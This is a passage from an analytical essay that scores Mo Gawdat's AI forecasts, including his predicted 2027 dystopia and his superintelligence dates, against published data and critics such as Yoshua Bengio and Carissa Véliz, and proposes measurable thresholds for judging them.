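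The economic part follows from his view of capitalism as "labour arbitrage", which means paying a worker one dollar and selling the work for two. Once machines do the work, the owners no longer need the workers. Governments would have to support the workers with a basic income, paid for by taxing the owners, who would press to cut the payments. He argued that war makes all of this worse, because lenders and arms manufacturers profit from it, and that armies have a reason to use up old weapons so that they can buy new ones.

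He expects the same race to end the dystopia. He thinks leaders will hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, until AI is in charge, and that a truly intelligent machine will avoid war because war wastes energy, money and lives. In his view, the dystopia is therefore the period before AI takes charge, when "super intelligent AI is reporting to stupid leaders".

Some of these links are plausible. Cheap drones have changed warfare, and a government that fears its citizens can use AI to watch them. The claim that countries fight to clear out their arsenals is much weaker, since Gawdat inferred it from weapons losing value over time and gave no example. Nothing in the chain supports the 2027 date. When Bartlett asked why the slope would begin that year, Gawdat talked about money and arms spending, which were just as relevant in 2024. He also said in the same conversation that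 the dystopia "has already started".

Gawdat's main change of mind since 2023 was about whether people could prevent the dystopia. In the earlier conversation he put the "immediate risks" three or four years away, which is consistent with 2027, but he thought there was "a very, very good possibility of making things better". He reckoned that if just 1% of people behaved as good parents to AI, it would learn decent values from them. Otherwise he expected "very unfamiliar territory" until the end of the 2040s. By August 2025 he considered the bad period certain, but he expected it to end several years sooner, by 2042 at the latest.

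He was not that certain throughout the conversation. He also said that changing course was "completely within our hands" and that he was begging to be wrong. The firm statement is the one to score because he presented it as his new position.

The "escalating signs" he expected in 2026 are formally not yet due, but he never said what a sign would look like, so a scorer could find some in the news of almost any year. One candidate is the American government's dispute with Anthropic, which had asked for assurances that the military would not use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that an appeals court upheld the decision in September. Gawdat could reasonably point to that. But in August another federal court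 had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, which counts against his claim that nobody can hold anyone in power accountable.

His predictions of a "clear slip" in 2027 and 12 to 15 years of harm are not yet due either, nor is his September claim that the world will be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. It is hard to say exactly what would make that claim true, but it will have failed if most people still have the same kind of job, the same routines and the same sort of government. His advice to the Barcelona audience was mild given that he expected so much change within 15 months. He recommended reading about AI for an hour a week, and trying out several tools instead of writing five-year plans.

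### Three tests for the end of 2027

The term "clear slip" needs a definition before 2027 begins. Published figures already cover three of the things Gawdat talks about, and a past value of each can serve as a threshold.

| Measure | Reference point | Threshold for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties: Freedom House's yearly count of countries that became more or less free | In 2020, 73 countries declined and 28 improved, a gap of 45 | A gap of more than 45 |
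| Military spending: the world total from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), after inflation | It rose 9.4% in 2024 | A rise of more than 9.4% |
| Unemployment: the official US rate | It was 4.3% in August 2025, when he made the prediction | An average of at least 6.3% from October to December |

The thresholds are high because the world was already getting worse by two of these measures. Freedom House has recorded a decline in global freedom every year since 2006, and the gap in 2020 was the widest of that period. The rise in military spending in 2024 was the steepest since at least the end of the Cold War, and took the total to $2.72 trillion, so the $2.71 trillion that Gawdat quotes is about right. Anyone could have predicted more of the same. An unemployment rate of 6.3% is where the US peaked after the recession of 2001, which was mild but unmistakable. (Gawdat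 did talk about 30% unemployment in America, but he was asking Bartlett to imagine it.)

The predicted slip could reasonably be scored as true if the world passes two of the thresholds, partly true if it passes one, and false if it passes none. Gawdat has not agreed to the thresholds or this scoring, and he might object that a slip can begin without breaking records. But he did say "clear", and a change too small to stand out from the previous 20 years would not be clear. The final figures should be available by about April 2028, when SIPRI normally publishes.

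Even if all three measures moved as Gawdat predicted, that would not show that AI was responsible. Pandemic restrictions strongly affected the 2020 figure for civil liberties, and military spending has climbed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Unemployment could even rise because AI disappointed, the opposite of Gawdat's reason. If AI earned too little to justify what companies have spent on it, they would stop building data centres and lay people off.

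Gawdat blames the way people use AI, so testing his claim requires evidence of that use. For jobs, researchers could repeat the payroll comparison and see whether occupations exposed to AI lost more workers than others. Freedom House explains its score for each country, so a scorer could count how many of the score declines involved AI surveillance. Military spending is the hardest to link to AI, because SIPRI's total covers salaries and tanks as well as autonomous weapons, and governments rarely publish what they spend on those weapons.

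## Weighing the criticism and the defences

### Whether anyone can date superintelligence

In January 2022 the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* published an article with forecasts that AI would overtake the human brain by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by mid-century. It quoted Gawdat as writing that the next century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. The article drew a reply from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

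In *Superintelligence*, Bengio argued that even the best AI researchers "cannot seriously make such predictions". They disagreed about how fast AI would advance and had no scientific way to settle the disagreement, because research does not move at a steady rate. Physicists have struggled for decades to unify the forces of nature, whereas deep learning advanced quickly after a breakthrough. He wrote that people should be warier of such predictions the more exact they look.

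The 20,000-year figure is a good example of what he meant. Kurzweil published it in 2001, and it depends on the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it ends with, a century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

If the rate doubles every 20 years instead, the same calculation gives 1,240 years. Progress has no unit, so nobody can measure how quickly the rate doubles, or whether it doubles at all.

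Bengio's warning about exactness is fair, but an exact date also makes a forecast easier to check. A forecast of 2029 is less likely to be right than one of "some time this century", but it is much easier to show wrong if it fails. A forecast with no date can't be checked on timing at all.

He also agreed with Gawdat more than his tone suggests. Because the brain is a machine, he argued, people should be able to build one at least as intelligent, and with more memory and fewer of our biases, it could surpass us. He doubted that AI would become *wildly* more intelligent, because some problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If each item added to a scheduling problem doubles the work, a computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more items in the same time. This counts against the billionfold claim, but it doesn't prevent AI from outclassing people, who face the same difficulty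 and often get by with approximate answers.

Bengio later shortened his own forecast. In July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away. Elsewhere that year he gave a range of five to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, which includes the 2029 date he had compared to science fiction.

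Gawdat was closer on timing than Bengio had been in early 2022, and Bengio was wrong that serious researchers would not make such predictions, since he soon made one himself. Bengio's objection to Gawdat's method still holds, because Gawdat had no better evidence in 2021 than Bengio did, and Gawdat's main dates were already in Kurzweil's book. Bengio's new forecast was also a wide range, which is a more honest way to express a guess. The two men seem to have met on friendlier terms since then. Criticsir's *Chasing Utopia* (2026), a page about Gawdat's documentary film, lists Bengio among the people Gawdat engaged with, though this does not mean Bengio endorses his dates.

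### What his career qualifies him to say

Bengio also wrote that Gawdat "was an office manager at Google" and that this was not sufficient grounds for an opinion on superintelligence. The job title is wrong, as Gawdat was a vice president and later chief business officer of Google X. *La Presse* publishes in French, so "office manager" may be a mistranslation of "chief business officer".

The correct title helps his case only a little, because he worked near AI researchers and was not one of them. He told Bartlett in 2023 that he had written code well into his 50s, but described his work at Google X as connecting "innovative technology and the real world".

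He has told his favourite story about that time in different ways, which suggests some caution about what he learned from it. Google X had a group of robot arms learning to pick up toys, and Gawdat walked past them on the way to his office. In a 2021 interview for *The Times*, he told Rifkind that one arm finally picked up a yellow ball, all the arms could do it the next day, and two days later they could pick up anything. In The Singju Post's transcript from 2023, the arm succeeded on a Friday, and by Monday all of them were picking up every yellow ball.

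In 2016, Sergey Levine and other Google researchers published results from what was probably the project Gawdat describes. Up to 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 grasp attempts over about two months. At the end they still failed on nearly one object in five. The advance was real but much slower than the overnight leap that Gawdat says convinced him of the danger.

His inside knowledge is also old. According to AI Directory, he left Google in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. When The Diary of a CEO billed him as a "Tech Whistleblower" in June 2026, he had been gone for eight years.

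A researcher might not have predicted better than Gawdat. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

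Ball's complaint conflicts with Bengio's, because Ball distrusts insiders and Bengio wants more expertise than Gawdat has. Bengio also wrote that a single expert researcher's opinion would not settle the question. Gawdat's career is therefore a poor reason to believe or dismiss his dates, and his past forecasts are better evidence.

### How much of the alarm is his own

Headlines have made Gawdat sound more extreme than he is, though he says many dramatic things himself. Rifkind's article opens with a glimpse of an apocalypse in a robot arm. "Apocalypse" was Rifkind's word, but Gawdat did say "we're creating God" and that people were turning AI systems into "absolute supervillains".

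Rifkind came away believing in the threat and called himself "half-convinced". The idea he called "sort of bollocks" was Gawdat's belief that a pebble is conscious of gravity. He doubted Gawdat's remedy, which was for everyone to treat AI, and each other, with love. Gawdat had already ruled out a change of course by the few thousand people who control AI, so Rifkind asked why it would be easier for billions of others to change. "It's not," Gawdat replied. "But it is the only way." By August 2025 Gawdat no longer thought people would change in time to avoid a dystopia, which was close to what Rifkind had told him four years earlier.

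The Diary of a CEO labelled the 2023 conversation an "EMERGENCY EPISODE". Gawdat rejected the word but went on to describe an emergency. When Bartlett asked whether AI was one, he said, "I don't like the word. It is an urgency," and warned against panic. He also said that killer robots were not what he feared, and that people who predicted the end of the world were not describing reality. Yet he called AI the most existential challenge humanity would ever face and "way bigger than COVID". When Bartlett later said that it sounded like an emergency, Gawdat compared the situation to a game of Tetris in which the player has just misplaced the crucial block and knows the game will soon be over.

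The coverage in August 2025 was a little better than its headlines. Gizmodo's headline announced a 15-year AI dystopia, using the top of Gawdat's range and blaming AI, but the article gave the full range of 12 to 15 years and explained that he blamed people. Fortune (2025) credited him with a remark about chief executives who celebrate replacing their staff and forget that AI will replace them too, although in the transcript he is repeating at least part of it from Max Tegmark. These faults are minor. The coverage would have been more useful if it had told readers that his forecast of furlough had failed a year earlier.

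Reviewers of *Chasing Utopia*, which reached British cinemas in May 2026, seem to have found Gawdat fairly measured. According to AI Directory, the *Financial Times* thought he avoided an end-of-the-world tone. AInauten's *Chasing Utopia review* reports that *The Guardian* found the film alarmed, but in proportion to the issues. AInauten itself complained that the film left little room for counter-arguments.

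The charge of sensationalism is therefore about half right. Gawdat does not predict extinction, and he expects a good outcome in the end. He closed a 2023 keynote by saying "we'll most likely be fine anyway", according to the Nordic Business Forum's summary. But someone who wants people to stay calm should not tell them that AI means "game over" for their way of life, as he told Bartlett that year.

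### Whether his forecasts can fail

The charge that Gawdat's predictions are unfalsifiable is wrong as a blanket claim. He predicted furlough by the middle of 2024, and it did not happen. His trillionaire forecast could also have failed. But much of his wording would let him deny that a prediction had failed.

Several of his time frames are loose, such as the one to seven years he allowed for mass job losses. He also put the start of the dystopia both in 2027 and in the past. He can point to the "clear slip" if 2027 is terrible, or say that the slope is only beginning if it is an ordinary year. Terms such as AGI and "unrecognisable" are similarly flexible, because he either changes the definition or never gives one.

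The opening of *Scary Smart* is an extreme case because both a catastrophe and a paradise would fit it. Gawdat imagines himself and the reader on a remote island, some years after AI has transformed the world. They might be hiding from the machines, or relaxing because the machines do all the work. He told Bartlett in 2023 that this would inevitably happen "in 10 years time", which would be 2033, then said that he used to give the date as 2055 and now thought 2037 was pivotal.

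Forecasters should change a date when new evidence warrants it, but they should also admit that the old forecast failed. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, says Musk quietly pushed back his date for superhuman AI. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply.

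Gawdat's record on revising his dates is mixed. He brought his AGI deadline forward from 2027 to 2026, which counts in his favour because it made the prediction more likely to fail. But he pushed back his forecast of a transformed world, from 2025 or 2026 to the end of 2027. A bet like those Marcus offers would help, because the two sides would have to agree on definitions first.

Warnings in general are also hard to test, because if the harm arrives the warning was right, and if it doesn't, that may mean that people listened. Gawdat told Bartlett in 2025, "I'm begging that I'm wrong," and there is no reason to doubt him, but hoping to be wrong doesn't make a forecast easier to test.

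If 2027 passes without a dystopia, though, Gawdat can't say that the world took his advice. In 2023 he asked governments to tax AI-powered businesses at 98% and spend the money on displaced workers or on safety research, but none has done so. He also said that developers should never have put AI on the open internet or taught it to write code, and they have since gone much further with both.

### The three inevitables

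Gawdat's main defence of his record is *Scary Smart*, especially its claims that nobody will stop AI, that it will become far smarter than people, and that bad things will happen. In April 2026 Digital Today reported his view that three forecasts he made in 2020 were coming true. Its list differs from the book's: the spread of AI is irreversible, machines are making more decisions, and AI may replace human abilities. Digital Today was citing an interview in Business Insider, so the change may not be Gawdat's.

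A likelihood ratio puts the idea of a baseline into numbers:

likelihood ratio = P(event, if he has real foresight) / P(event, if he has none)

A ratio of 10 would be good evidence of foresight, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all.

The prediction that "bad things will happen" scores about 1. Any powerful technology harms somebody, and AI had already done so when Gawdat was writing. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Bengio, who was not trying to support Gawdat, listed biased decisions and killer drones among harms that already existed in 2022.

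The claim that AI will become far smarter than people deserves more credit. Most researchers at the time expected human-level AI much later, and progress since then has favoured Gawdat's view. But in April 2026 he supported the claim with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, three years before his forecast. Recommendation algorithms, his example of machines that make decisions for us, also predate the forecast, so neither example can count in its favour.

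"AI cannot be stopped" is the most interesting of the three because Gawdat gives an argument for it. Each company does better by continuing to develop AI, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gawdat pointed to the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. He said that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could not stop because his company would suffer if others continued, and that rivals, or a 14-year-old in a garage, might carry on in secret.

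So far he has been right, since no leading company paused. The idea was not new, though, as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had described the danger of such a race in 2014. Nor does the failure to stop AI so far show that stopping it is impossible. People can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they can check on each other and punish cheats, as countries do with nuclear inspections. The real disagreement is therefore about whether anyone could detect a company that broke an agreement. The teenager in the garage is a weak example, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre that is hard to hide. Secret work inside an existing data centre is a more serious difficulty.

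The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz rejects this kind of inevitability. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) argues that technology companies call the future they want inevitable so that people will stop resisting it. Her counterexample is camera glasses, which failed once because the public didn't want them. She does not name Gawdat or anyone else whose predictions she attacks. Her argument works better for products that people can refuse to buy than for military AI, which governments would want even if consumers did not. It also overlaps with Gawdat's view, since both think the danger comes from the people who make and use AI.

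### Following the money

In August 2025, while talking about Sam Altman, Gawdat told Bartlett's audience to "follow the money" and ask what anyone making claims about AI stands to gain. Véliz recommends asking the same question, and also asking where a number comes from.

Gawdat gains a fair amount when people think AI is urgent, and a predicted catastrophe attracts more attention if it has a date. He sells books and films about AI, gives paid talks and co-founded Emma.love. Coyote PR's *AI Doc “Chasing Utopia” is hitting UK cinemas this May* gave 15 May 2026 as the film's release date and quoted him calling AI "the absolute most important topic in your entire lifetime". Seventeen days later he was back on The Diary of a CEO, whose publicity mentioned his next book, *Alive*, due that October.

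His incentives are weaker than those of the people who run AI companies, though. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers regard these leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin. Those claims help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Gawdat has no laboratory to finance, and he was rich long before he wrote about AI. He once bought two Rolls-Royces online in one night because he was bored. He says he has no interest in making money from Emma.love, even if it becomes worth a billion dollars. The 98% tax he proposes would also fall on businesses like his own.

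A financial interest is a reason to check Gawdat's numbers, particularly those that only he can verify, such as how many engineers Emma.love would once have needed, but it does not make his forecasts false. Véliz's other question is more damaging, because he never showed Bartlett how he arrived at 12 to 15 years for the dystopia.

### Being early as a public service

Bartlett is his most influential supporter. He introduced the 2023 conversation as probably the most important episode he had ever recorded, and said that an uncomfortable discussion had to come before any change. He once recommended one of their conversations to a young man in prison. His support is for Gawdat's message more than his dates, and he has argued with him on air. In 2025 he suggested that people had probably predicted disaster when the tractor arrived too. "It could be," Gawdat conceded. (Bartlett has an interest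 of his own, of course, since he opened the 2023 episode by asking viewers to subscribe.)

Gawdat's best defence is that he wants governments to prepare. He compares AI to Covid, which governments could have acted on at the first patient, or at least the fiftieth, instead of waiting until it was everywhere. Preparation can make sense even if the forecast is probably wrong. If *p* is the chance of the event, *C* the cost of preparing and *B* the loss that preparation would avoid, a government should prepare when

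*p* > *C* / *B*

If drawing up a furlough scheme cost £100 million and the scheme would save £10 billion in a crisis (both figures are invented), it would be worth drawing up if the chance of a crisis were above 1%. A minister could therefore think Gawdat 95% likely to be wrong and still act on his warning.

That is a good argument for plans that governments can keep in reserve, but a much worse one for a 98% tax, which would do damage immediately, whether or not the job losses came.

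The case for preparing now also does not need Gawdat's dates. In the Nordic Business Forum's paraphrase, he said that the precise date of AGI makes no real difference because the world should prepare anyway. Bengio reached almost the same conclusion in the article that attacked Gawdat, arguing that governments should start regulating AI now because nobody knows how fast it will advance.

Gawdat might answer that nobody listens to a warning without a date, and the size of his audience suggests he has a point. He also says that anyone who claims to predict the future is "arrogant", because AI has never moved so fast. But he is rarely this modest in his forecasts, where he offers guarantees and says there is "no escaping" the dystopia. A minister who believed him in June 2023 would have rushed to set up a furlough scheme within a year, found no use for it, and been harder to persuade the next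 time.
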